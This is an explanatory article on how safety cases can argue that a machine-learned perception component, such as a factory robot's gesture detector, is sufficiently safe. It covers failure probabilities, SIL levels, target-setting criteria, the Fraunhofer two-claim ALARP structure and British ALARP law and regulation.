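# Generic assurance-case structures for arguing that a data-driven model is sufficiently safe

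## Assurance cases and the problem of learned models

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property when used for a stated purpose under stated conditions. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Several industries already require one. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, gives examples. In Australia, nobody may build or operate an offshore petroleum facility without a safety case in force, and in Britain, a gas transporter needs an accepted safety case before it may convey gas.

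The industries that first adopted safety cases dealt with pipework, signalling relays and hand-written software. Engineers now want to use models learned from data in similar roles, such as recognising a person in front of a robot, and researchers have proposed reusable structures for arguing that such a model is safe enough. Fraunhofer IESE (a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern) and the University of York are both active in this work but disagree on how the argument should branch.

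### The parts of the argument

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable" artefact that supports a top-level claim by systematic argument, with its evidence and its assumptions made explicit. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the idea with a component that detects whether a worker is in a certain area. Suppose that it uses an infrared camera, and that a robot arm stops whenever the component reports a worker or signals a fault. A small assurance case for it might look like this:

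- Claim 1: whenever a worker is in the marked area, the component reports a worker or signals a fault.
  - Reasoning step: the component can stay silent only if the camera delivers no usable image and nothing notices, or if the software overlooks the worker in a usable image.
    - Claim 2: the camera delivers a usable image or signals a fault. Evidence: a reliability analysis of the camera, and records of tests in which engineers covered or unplugged it.
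    - Claim 3: the software finds the worker in every usable image. Evidence: a code review and test results.
  - Assumption: the workers' clothing lets through enough body heat for the camera to register.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, found at the ends of the branches, is a document or record that bears directly on a claim. The reasoning step is the inference that claim 1 is true if claims 2 and 3 are true and the assumption holds. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. If it is false, the argument no longer establishes the claim above it, which here is claim 1.

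Writing the argument out like this lets an auditor challenge it. For example, an auditor might ask whether the report could arrive too late to stop the arm. If it could, the reasoning step has overlooked a third way to fail, and the tree needs another claim. The auditor should also question the assumptions. Some concern another supplier's component, and a manufacturer can discharge these by joining that supplier's assurance case to its own. Adler and Klaes note that the assumption about clothing is different because no other component can make it true. It has to become a limit on use, such as a rule about what people may wear in the hall.

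Evidence can also count against a claim. Under the working group's guidance, the author must include such evidence and should change the claim or the argument until it holds despite that evidence. This situation is routine for learned models because testing them nearly always reveals errors.

Much of a tree like this could be reused for other components. An argument pattern is such a tree with the specific details replaced by placeholders, so that "the software finds the worker" becomes "the software finds {object}" and the next author fills in the object. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) value patterns because they save effort and spread good practice, but warn that using a pattern in the wrong setting can be dangerous. A pattern should therefore come with a description as well as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case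 Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) lists topics for that description, including when the pattern applies and what work remains after someone applies it.

Authors mostly draw their trees in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s, shows claims as rectangles called goals, reasoning steps as parallelograms called strategies, and references to evidence as circles called solutions. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which the company Adelard developed and describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, uses only the three elements in its name and lets the author omit the argument where the step is obvious. The choice of notation matters little for what follows. The GSN standard itself states that using the notation does not make the argument true.

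### What a learned model lacks

The small tree has a problem at Claim 3 if the detection software is a data-driven model, meaning that its behaviour comes from data rather than from step-by-step instructions written by a programmer.

Developers usually build such a model by supervised learning. They collect a training set of *n* examples, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), in which each *x* is an input (here an image) and each *y* is the right answer, usually a label that a person has assigned. The labels stand for the values of some true function *f* that nobody can write down. Training is the search for a function *h* that comes close to *f*. The developers choose a type of model with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and define a loss, which measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the labels. An algorithm changes the parameters step by step to make the loss small.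 The developers want generalisation, which means that *h* is also right on images that were not in the training set. One frame from an ordinary high-definition camera consists of more than six million numbers, and no training set comes close to covering the images such a camera could produce.

A programmed function, by contrast, can be checked directly against its requirement. If the requirement is "stop the arm when the distance falls below two metres", a reviewer can find and read the code that implements it, then test the function just above and just below two metres. This check is possible because the requirement defines the correct output and a person can follow the implementation.

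A learned model has neither a detailed specification nor code that can be checked against one. Its developers can state requirements for the task, such as finding people of any height in any lighting, but they cannot give a rule that settles, for every possible image, whether it shows a worker. If they could, they would have programmed the rule instead of training a model. The data set takes the place of the detailed specification, as Paterson and colleagues put it, and a data set gives the right answer only for the examples it contains. The program code of a neural network is general-purpose arithmetic that could also sort photographs of birds. The values of its parameters make it a worker detector, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. A reviewer could confirm that every line of code is correct and still not know whether the model overlooks people who crouch.

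Paterson and colleagues conclude that established software assurance methods do not apply to learned components, and that the new stages (collecting data, choosing a model and training it) need their own assurance methods.

Developers rarely deploy a model without checks, such as a test of whether an image is too dark to judge. The model and its checks together make up the data-driven component. Distinguishing the component from the model matters for safety because a wrong output may do no harm if the component flags it as doubtful.

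### Why a failure probability makes sense

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware faults from systematic faults. According to the International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia, random hardware faults have physical causes, such as wear, and occur at unpredictable times, while systematic faults are errors in the specification or design that cause a failure under particular conditions, such as a certain combination of inputs or a certain environmental condition. The two need different remedies. A backup relay will usually still work when the first has worn out, but a backup computer running the same program as the first will fail on the same input at the same time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the usual calculations of how redundancy improves reliability leave out design faults.

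Functional safety standards treat all software faults as systematic, including those in learned models. A model in the same internal state returns the same answer to the same image, right or wrong. It can therefore seem odd to say that a model fails with a probability of one in a thousand, since on any given image it either fails or it doesn't.

The chance lies in which image comes next. Let *F* be the set of inputs on which the model is wrong in a way that matters. Once training is over, *F* is fixed. Let *X* be the next input that operation presents. Nobody knows *X* in advance, but some inputs are more common than others, so *X* has a probability distribution. The failure probability is then

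*p* = Pr(*X* ∈ *F*),

the chance that the next input falls in the set where the model is wrong. Say that a detector overlooks crouching workers, always, and makes no other mistake. In a hall where one entry in 500 is by somebody crouching, it fails with probability 0.002 per entry. Move it to a repair shop where people crouch in one entry out of twenty, and the figure is 0.05. Not one parameter has changed.

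A failure probability therefore describes a model together with its conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability depends on its environment and may differ greatly from one user to another. Tests give the right number only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in real operation. For a learned model, the conditions of use are called the target application scope (in driving, the operational design domain), and a claim about failure probability has no definite meaning until that scope is specified.

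The safety argument must also specify which errors count. Kläs (also spelled Klaes), Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The dangerous event is that the component overlooks a stop sign without marking its answer as doubtful. Seeing a sign where there is none is also an error, but it isn't counted because it does not send the car across the junction. Safety engineers call overlooking the sign a critical failure mode, meaning an error that can contribute to harm. In this example, the probability of overlooking a sign without a warning must stay below 0.002.

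Kläs and colleagues give two reasons for using a probability for learned models, even though the standards set none for software. Systematic faults are very likely to remain in a learned model whatever its developers do, and good techniques exist for estimating how often operation will trigger them. They add that systematic faults contribute to the real failure rate of a safety function whether or not the calculation includes them.

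Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to this approach because the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run, an assumption that real programs violate. One of their examples is a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without error for about 35,000 hours and then failed on leap day 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that none of these examples meets the conditions for applying the model. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, recommends probabilistic testing of software, while DO-178C, which covers airborne software, gives no credit for failure rates derived this way.

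The example of the counter has little force against a model that judges each image separately, because such a model has no memory in which a count could build up. Successive frames of the same crouching worker are still not independent trials, so it is safer to count entries than images. The leap-day example is harder to dismiss, because a learned model can face a similar problem in its first winter, when workers put on insulated jackets that appear in none of the test images. Ladkin's reply also holds here, since the test images did not represent operation, but it means that someone has to show that the test images are representative.

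### Safety integrity levels

The IEC (2022), which publishes IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Engineers determine the level by estimating the risk that would exist if the function failed. The level sets how reliable the function must be and which measures its developers must take against faults. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the reliability ranges, which limit failures per demand for a function that acts only when called upon, such as an emergency shutdown, and failures per hour for one that works all the time, such as collision avoidance.

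| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In practice, engineers apply these numbers only to random hardware failures. The standard addresses systematic faults, which include all software faults, with tables that list techniques for each SIL at each step of development. These tables were written for programmed software.

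Somebody who wants to use a learned model in a safety function thus has no accepted list to work through. *Safety in AI systems*, from KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety and standardisation, notes that assurance cases generally suit technologies with too short a record in safety-critical use, and learned models are plainly among them. But the definition of an assurance case calls for claims, reasoning and evidence without specifying which claims. Claim 3 in the small tree cannot be kept as written, because no learned model finds the worker in every usable image. A weaker claim has to replace it, and the rival structures differ over what a developer must show before a learned model may be used in a safety function.

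## Splitting "sufficiently safe" into two claims

Since every learned model makes some errors, a developer can claim at most that the model is sufficiently safe, and the argument must define "sufficiently". In 2021, Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE defined it through two claims. The first is that the risk from the model's failures is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The second is that the model meets a numerical target for how often it may fail. In 2022, Adler and Klaes added two steps before these claims.

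The group's example is a mobile robot that carries material around a factory. Driverless transport vehicles already do this without a learned model in their safety functions, but they perceive their surroundings only crudely, which limits where a factory can use them. A forklift driver adjusts speed and distance to the people nearby, watching how fast and in what direction they walk, whether they have made eye contact and whether they are waving the truck through. A robot that moves through the same hall with similar freedom needs a component that judges whether a person has noticed it and is giving way. The critical failure mode is reporting that the person has given way when they have not. The safety requirement is that this happens in at most one of *N* cases.

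The group leaves *N* open, and anyone who reuses the example must also decide what counts as a case. For stop signs, Kläs and colleagues count only images that contain a sign, because the dangerous error cannot occur in the others. By the same reasoning, a case here is an encounter in which the person has not given way. This choice affects the error rate. If people give way in nine encounters out of ten, one error in 1,000 cases is one error in 10,000 encounters.

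### Avoiding the model, then limiting the harm

Adler and Klaes first want the manufacturer to show that the system avoids data-driven models as far as reasonably practicable. In practice, the manufacturer must argue that conventional safety-critical software could hardly do the job. For the robot, the obvious conventional alternative is a laser scanner that triggers an emergency stop whenever someone comes near. Engineers know how to assure such a scanner, but the robot would also halt for people who have stepped aside and are waving it past. In a busy hall it might hardly move, so the manufacturer could reasonably argue for a learned model. The same argument would fail in an aisle that one person crosses each hour, because an occasional stop would hardly matter.

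The manufacturer then has to reduce the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable through the system's architecture. Adler and Klaes mention fault-tolerance mechanisms and plausibility checks. For instance, the robot could keep its scanner but shorten the stopping range, and pass people only at walking pace. A plausibility check could compare the model's output with the person's movement, since someone still walking towards the robot's path has probably not given way. With these measures, most wrong detections would end in a late stop rather than a collision.

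This order resembles the one in EN ISO 12100, a machine safety standard. Designers who follow the standard first try to remove a hazard, for example by fitting a weaker motor. They then add protective devices, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. Adler and Klaes consider this method insufficient for autonomous machines, because removing a hazard by design often makes the machine much less useful. A robot gripper with little speed and force is safe around people but slow. A protective function that limits the speed only when a person is close would preserve most of the performance, but it has to recognise the situation, and learned models are a powerful way to do that.

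After both steps, the manufacturer makes a separate claim of sufficient safety for every data-driven model in the system. In 2021, the ALARP claim was worded in terms of "safety risk", which combines how often a failure happens with how much harm it does. The 2022 wording covers only the probabilities of the critical failure modes, which fits a structure that already deals with harm in an earlier step. *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) also states the top claim for the whole data-driven component, not just the model, so that the argument can include the checks built around the model.

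### Why one claim is not enough

A model may still be dangerous after its developers have done everything practicable. The Fraunhofer group gives the example of a state-of-the-art traffic-sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200. Its developers may have taken every reasonable measure, yet a car that passes ten stop signs a day and relies on this component alone would overlook one about every three weeks. For this reason, the ALARP principle has always come with an upper limit on risk. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, describe three zones. Risk above the limit is unacceptable, whatever it costs to reduce. The principle applies in the middle zone, and in the lowest zone the risk is so low that no further measures are necessary. A target failure probability sets the upper limit for a data-driven model.

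A target alone can also be too weak. Kläs and colleagues imagine a warning that helps an operator avoid a mistake with so little risk that people have always accepted it without a warning. Even a warning that often fails to appear is better than none, so the acceptable failure probability is far higher than the values in IEC 61508. A developer could meet that target with a careless first attempt and leave easy improvements undone. The ALARP claim prevents this by requiring the developer to show that no reasonable improvement remains.

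Technical progress affects the two claims differently. Methods for building learned models change quickly, so a fixed list of safety measures could soon stop reflecting what is practicable. Under the ALARP claim, developers have to consider a new method that makes the robot's model safer at modest cost, even if the model already meets its target. The target stays the same when methods improve, and it is not relaxed if the best available method is poor.

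The group also thought that earlier argument patterns left the criterion for accepting risk implicit or mixed several criteria together, and they hoped to fix this. For example, neuron coverage measures how much of a neural network a set of tests activates, but the group found neither practical experience nor empirical evidence that any particular level is sufficient. An author who places a coverage result directly under "the model is sufficiently safe" therefore cannot explain why 90% is enough and 80% is not. Under the ALARP claim, the author has the easier task of showing whether more coverage would still bring improvements worth their cost, though the evidence for the target has to come from elsewhere.

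### Where the target comes from

The Fraunhofer group does not derive *N* for the robot. It thinks the derivation depends on the function and its use, and has little to do with whether the function is learned from data. Kläs and colleagues assume that the whole safety function has a target, and that engineers can use established methods such as fault tree analysis to work out the data-driven component's share. They discuss three possible criteria for setting the overall target.

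Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the risk of death that people already face. Haugen and Rausand describe its use in German transport. The baseline covers deaths from technical causes, broadly defined to include work, machines, transport and sport. It is lowest for children aged 5 to 15, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new transport system can raise this figure by at most 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the baseline.

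MEM requires no earlier system for comparison, so engineers can apply it to a function that never existed before. The targets are strict, however. Suppose that a worker meets the robot 20 times a day without giving way, on 250 days a year, and that one wrong detection in 1,000 kills the worker. If the model errs with probability *p* per case, the yearly risk of death is

5,000 × *p* × 0.001 = 5*p*.

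To keep this below 10⁻⁵, *p* must be below 2 × 10⁻⁶, which makes *N* 500,000. Even then, a single failure mode would use up the robot's entire allowance. Adler and Klaes put the usual error rate of data-driven models on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000. Limiting the harm can help a great deal. If slower passing and the short-range scanner mean that only one wrong detection in 100,000 is fatal, *N* falls to 5,000.

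Developers may apply MEM without choosing it. Kläs and colleagues note that developers could take the target from existing safety standards, which derived their values from MEM.

*Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), French for "globally at least as good", requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. "Globally" means that the new system may be worse in some respects if it is at least as safe overall. Haugen and Rausand point out that the criterion ignores how the risk is distributed.

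The Fraunhofer group thinks GAMAB hardly applies to many learned functions, because engineers mostly use learned models for tasks that no technical system could do before. For example, no earlier machine judged whether factory workers were giving way, so there is nothing to compare the robot with.

French regulators have met this difficulty. French law requires automated road transport systems to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to comparable systems. STRMTG, the state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, explains how to show this in its *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025). It expects the reference system to be an automated road transport system too, and to have run for at least two years with a good record under comparable conditions. The designers may offset a weakness in one part with a strength in another, but they may not count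 the safety gained when passengers switch to the new system from ordinary road traffic. STRMTG accepts that innovative functions may have no suitable reference, in which case the designers must carry out a detailed risk analysis.

For that analysis, STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) recommends basing collision targets on the accident records of human-driven vehicles, with cautious assumptions and safety margins. The reference is a competent and careful professional driver. This turns a comparison between machines into one between a machine and a person, which is the idea behind the third criterion.

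A positive risk balance (PRB) means that an automated system causes less harm than the people who did the task before. In 2017 a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles. UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 have since taken human driving performance as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). ISO's 2025 specification for automated driving, *Road vehicles*, includes a "quantitative risk balance" among its example solutions.

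This criterion suits new functions because people have usually done the task before, even if no machine has. The robot would have to be at least as safe as a forklift driver. The Fraunhofer group adds that the resulting target can be less demanding than one derived from MEM, since human drivers also make mistakes.

Setting the number is still difficult. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn against using a national average for road deaths. The comparison should match the conditions of use and account for who bears the risk. A factory robot could injure fewer people than forklifts do on average, yet be worse for visitors, whose gestures differ from those of the trained staff in its data. Koopman and Widen therefore treat a positive risk balance as only one of several conditions for an acceptable automated vehicle. Another is that the vehicle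 must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups. The Fraunhofer structure can include this condition if the author sets separate targets for the groups concerned, but the two claims do not require separate targets.

Accident records also count collisions, whereas the robot's requirement concerns misread gestures. STRMTG describes a way to get from one to the other. Let *T* be the highest acceptable accident rate, *rᵢ* the rate at which dangerous situation *i* arises, and *qᵢ* the probability that the situation then leads to an accident. The designers must ensure that

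Σ *rᵢqᵢ* ≤ *T*.

They then divide each *rᵢ* among the functions that can cause the situation. If the situation is a robot starting to move while somebody is in its path, one share goes to the gesture model and another to the brakes. Before the allocation, the designers subtract from *T* the share of accidents that they cannot treat numerically, such as those due to poor maintenance. This step involves some judgement, because an expert initially estimates that share.

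STRMTG and the Fraunhofer group differ at the last step. STRMTG divides each function's share between breakdowns of the electronics and "functional insufficiencies", which include misinterpreting a situation. A misread gesture is one such insufficiency. STRMTG calls the share for insufficiencies a rate only for convenience, and uses it to decide how thorough the analysis, verification and testing must be. The Fraunhofer group treats its probability as a real quantity to estimate from tests and compare with the target.

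### When each claim decides the investment

The Fraunhofer group explains the relation between the claims with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the effort or cost of making the model safer. The vertical axis shows the uncertainty that remains, which here means the probability of a safety-critical failure. The curve falls as the developers spend more, but each further improvement costs more than the last. The graph has three marked points:

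- At A, the curve reaches *u*, the highest acceptable uncertainty. For the robot, *u* is 1/*N*.
- At B, further spending buys so little safety that it is no longer reasonable, and the ALARP claim is satisfied.
- At C, the developers can show with the required confidence that the uncertainty is below *u*, and the target claim is satisfied.

Let *U*(*c*) be the uncertainty left after spending *c*. At A, *U*(*c*) = *u*. At B, the reduction in uncertainty per unit of further cost, −*U*′(*c*), has fallen to α, the lowest ratio of benefit to cost that still counts as reasonable. The developers need to spend the larger of the costs at B and C.

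C lies to the right of A because a test covers only a sample of the cases that will arise in operation. The group suggests that the probability of wrongly confirming the target might have to be below 0.0001, a confidence level of 0.9999. If *N* is 1,000 and the developers test 10,000 cases, a model exactly at A would make about ten errors, but it must make none to pass at this confidence level. The developers must therefore make the model much better than the target or collect many more test cases.

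If C lies to the right of B, the target determines the investment, and the developers have to spend more than the balance of cost and benefit would justify. This is likely for the robot if *N* is 500,000. The group asks whether anyone should pursue such a product at all, but does not regard this as directly a safety question. If B lies to the right of C, as with the operator warning, the ALARP claim determines the investment, and the developers must keep investing after they meet the target until further improvements stop being worthwhile.

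The curve may also flatten out above *u*. In that case, no amount of spending produces an acceptable model with current methods, and this may be true of the stop-sign recogniser. The manufacturer can then revise the system's architecture to reduce harm further, which would allow a higher *u*, or give up the application.

In a real project nobody can draw this curve in advance. The developers know roughly what they have achieved so far and must guess what the next measure would achieve. The value of α is also a matter of judgement, which comes up again with the ALARP claim.

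### Which phase supports which claim

The Fraunhofer group supports the two claims by going through the phases of the model's lifecycle: specification, construction, analysis, testing and operation. Each phase supports one or both claims. The group uses phases because it considers a lifecycle model the most promising way to argue that nothing is missing.

| Phase | Failure probability is as low as reasonably practicable | Target is met |
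|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes: the requirements guide all later safety work | Yes: it fixes the target and the conditions of use |
| Construction | Yes: design and training choices reduce failures | No: developers fit the model here without soundly testing it |
| Analysis | Yes: developers find weaknesses and see when improvement levels off | No: the results have already influenced the model |
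| Testing | No: testing leaves the model as it is | Yes: testers measure failures on unseen, representative data |
| Operation | Yes: new data improve the model, and checks catch doubtful outputs | Yes: checks detect use outside the specified conditions |

Specification covers the task, the target application scope, the safety requirements and constraints such as the available computing power. Most of this work is the same for any software. In an article that KAN published, Adler and Kläs call the two claims "independent lines of argument", but both rest on the specification. If it omits the fact that some workers cross the hall on bicycles, the developers will not train the model for cyclists and the testers will not look for failures with them. In that case, an auditor cannot treat the success of one claim as a check on the other.

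During construction, developers build the model from training data, choosing the model type, settings, learning algorithm and stopping point largely by trial and error. Kläs and colleagues see little sense in prescribing such choices, for example by demanding a minimum number of passes through the training data. Developers should instead monitor how much each measure achieves. If they are trying random combinations of settings for the gesture model, they should continue as long as the model shows reasonable improvement. The group points out that construction and analysis are necessary for reaching the target because they remove faults, but provide no evidence that the model has reached it, since they do not show how often the remaining faults will cause a failure.

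In the analysis phase, developers run the model on data to find out how to improve it, and they also use methods that help explain its outputs. If the gesture model often mistakes a raised phone for a wave, they go back to construction and add suitable examples. Analysis is easy to confuse with testing because developers run the model on data in both.

Results obtained in this way tend to look too good. Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the model, each with a true error rate of 1%, and test each on 1,000 cases. A typical version makes ten errors, but if the versions err independently, the luckiest will probably make only about five. The developers keep that version, and its measured error rate is about half the true one. Evidence for the target therefore has to come from cases that were not used to build or choose the model.

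Testing provides that evidence, and nobody tries to improve the model in this phase. A good result does not show whether the developers could have built a better model with little extra effort, so it does not support the ALARP claim. If the model fails the test, the developers can return to construction, but any test cases they use to make changes are no longer unseen, so they need new ones for the next attempt.

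During operation, the manufacturer can collect difficult encounters and use them to improve the robot's model during maintenance. A runtime monitor, which runs while the robot is working, can recognise situations in which the model is unreliable, such as the group's example of lighting that makes a false detection much more likely. The robot could then slow down or wait. Both measures reduce the risk and so support the ALARP claim.

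Another reason the target claim needs support from operation is that test results apply only to the conditions the specification describes, and the factory may change after the test. The manager might send the robot into an outdoor yard, or the staff might adopt new hand signals. Someone has to notice such changes, because the test evidence no longer applies once they happen. Adler and Klaes suggest attaching safety performance indicators, which are quantities measured in operation, to the claims and assumptions to check that they still hold. For the robot, one indicator could be how often people fail to give way. If this happens more often than the designers assumed, the same error rate per case produces more accidents.

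### Why there is no data phase

The Fraunhofer group's structure has three separate data lifecycles, for training, analysis and test data, which run alongside its phases. Each lifecycle has its own measures to ensure that the data are suitable. The group deliberately leaves out the initial phase of collecting and preparing data that appears in many descriptions of machine learning. It argues that a single data phase would not match how projects work and would not give enough weight to data, which matter in every phase.

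The three sets must be separate because they serve different purposes. Training data should help the model learn, so the robot's developers may include rare gestures and badly lit scenes far more often than they occur in the hall. They can also choose analysis data to probe suspected weaknesses. Test data, however, must be unseen, correctly labelled and representative of the target application scope, as Kläs and colleagues require.

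A mixture of cases that is good for training can make a test misleading. Suppose that the gesture model errs in one of every 5,000 well-lit cases and one of every 100 badly lit cases, and that only 1% of real cases are badly lit. Its true error rate is then about one in 3,400. On a test set with a third of its cases badly lit, the measured rate would be about one in 290, and the developers might reject a usable model. On a test set with no badly lit cases, the rate would be one in 5,000, and they could accept a model that misses its target.

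## Arguing that failure probabilities are as low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP principle comes from British safety law, but the Fraunhofer group adopted it without a legal definition. The ALARP claim is therefore easier or harder to satisfy depending on what "reasonably practicable" means, and British courts and regulators interpret the phrase more strictly than people do in ordinary speech.

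### The legal test

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A section of an underground mine roadway collapsed and killed Mr Edwards, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless it could prove that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* reports that the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

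Lord Justice Asquith described this proof as a computation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The defence succeeds only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should receive.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, bases its guidance on this judgment. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the test does not weigh costs and benefits equally, because employers have to adopt a measure unless they can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five people bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

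Let *C* be the cost of a measure and *B* the money value of the harm it prevents. An employer may leave the measure out only if

*C* / *B* > *D*,

where *D* is the disproportion factor. It is at least 1 and rises with the risk, but HSE has no formula for it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the case of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, eliminating the risk would be worth £9,283. A factor above 10 is unlikely even for such an accident, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

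In the Fraunhofer group's graph, α is the lowest acceptable ratio of benefit to cost. When benefits are expressed in money, the British test sets α at 1/*D*. *D* rises with the risk, so α falls, and developers of a more dangerous system must accept worse value for money before they stop reducing the risk.

The group also lets α depend on the product's business case. This conflicts with the British guidance, because HSE does not accept a firm's ability to pay or a project's financial viability as a reason to leave out a measure. If several options pass the cost test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. A robot maker with thin margins could therefore satisfy the Fraunhofer version of the claim but not the British one.

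In Britain, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives numerical boundaries for the regions of risk used with the ALARP principle. The highest tolerable risk of death is one in 1,000 per year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. HSE notes that the upper limits rarely matter. In construction, for example, about one worker in 21,000 died in the year to 2000, far below the limit, so most of the pressure to improve came from the ALARP duty. Employers must take any reasonably practicable measure even when a risk is broadly acceptable, although inspectors do not usually ask for further reductions.

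The word "gross" may be dropped from the gross disproportion test. In *Quantum v Baker*, a judge called the test an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires employers only to do what is reasonably practicable. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took up this remark in 2025 and proposed asking only whether a measure is proportionate. The taskforce also argued in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the government, not individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), the government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. However, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days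 late by the end of September.

### Good practice, and what the nuclear regulator says about AI

Inspectors seldom carry out Asquith's computation. They usually compare what an employer does with relevant good practice, meaning the standards of risk control that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. An employer who follows these standards does not have to justify each measure from scratch. If a technology is too new to have its own good practice, the employer should follow existing good practice where it applies, then identify further measures and compare how much each would reduce the risk with what it would cost.

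The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, worked with four nuclear companies to examine two uses of learned models, one to find defects in X-ray images of welds and the other to sort and characterise radioactive waste. ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with the existing rules, including the duty to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ONR, *Regulatory sandboxing*, 2026). It also found that good practice for AI in the nuclear sector is still emerging, and that extensive use and regulatory scrutiny have yet to validate it. These findings are not a formal regulatory position. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, and the final version is expected in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

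ONR thinks that companies can still use established risk assessment methods for systems that contain AI. They should compare the AI with the alternatives over the whole life of the system, although there is often little real-world data for this. In the waste example, workers who sort the waste by hand, with gamma checks, currently put nothing in the wrong category, while the model detects about 80% of the items it should, so an argument based on the model's accuracy alone would fail. The company hopes to sort faster without losing accuracy, and keeps a separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, to check the items the model picks out.

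The consultancy Adelard reached a similar view in research for ONR. Its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) says that anyone who deploys AI must show that the benefits outweigh the risks it introduces, and that those risks are ALARP. Standards offer limited help in showing that risks are ALARP. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) concludes that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for judging deployed systems.

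### Evidence from four phases

Without a standard to follow, developers have to produce their own evidence, which the Fraunhofer structure collects from every lifecycle phase except testing.

The specification is the reference point, and ONR warns that incomplete requirements make it hard to identify failures and balance risks. An auditor should also look closely at the specification's constraints, because they can rule out good options before anyone has considered them. Suppose the specification limits the gesture model to a small processor. If a processor costing €300 more would allow a much safer model, the limit is a decision about cost and needs the same justification as any other cost decision.

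The most useful evidence about construction is a log of what the developers tried, including attempts that failed, the resources each attempt took and how it changed the failure probability. An auditor who sees only the final design cannot tell how many alternatives the developers compared it with, if any.

Some measures, such as raising a decision threshold, cost almost nothing to build. The gesture model probably outputs a score, and the robot passes if the score is above some threshold. Raising the threshold makes the critical failure rarer, but the robot will wait more often for people who have given way. ONR describes the same trade-off for weld images, where false alarms cause extra work and missed defects create a safety risk. A higher threshold reduces production, and the HSE checklist allows a company to count that loss as a cost. The developers therefore need to record how often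 the robot would wait at several thresholds and justify the one they chose.

During analysis, developers break down the remaining errors by condition, such as lighting, clothing or type of gesture, to decide which measure to try next. If 60% of the errors occur in the dark, for instance, adding night images is an obvious next step. Repeating the measurement after every change shows whether the model is still improving.

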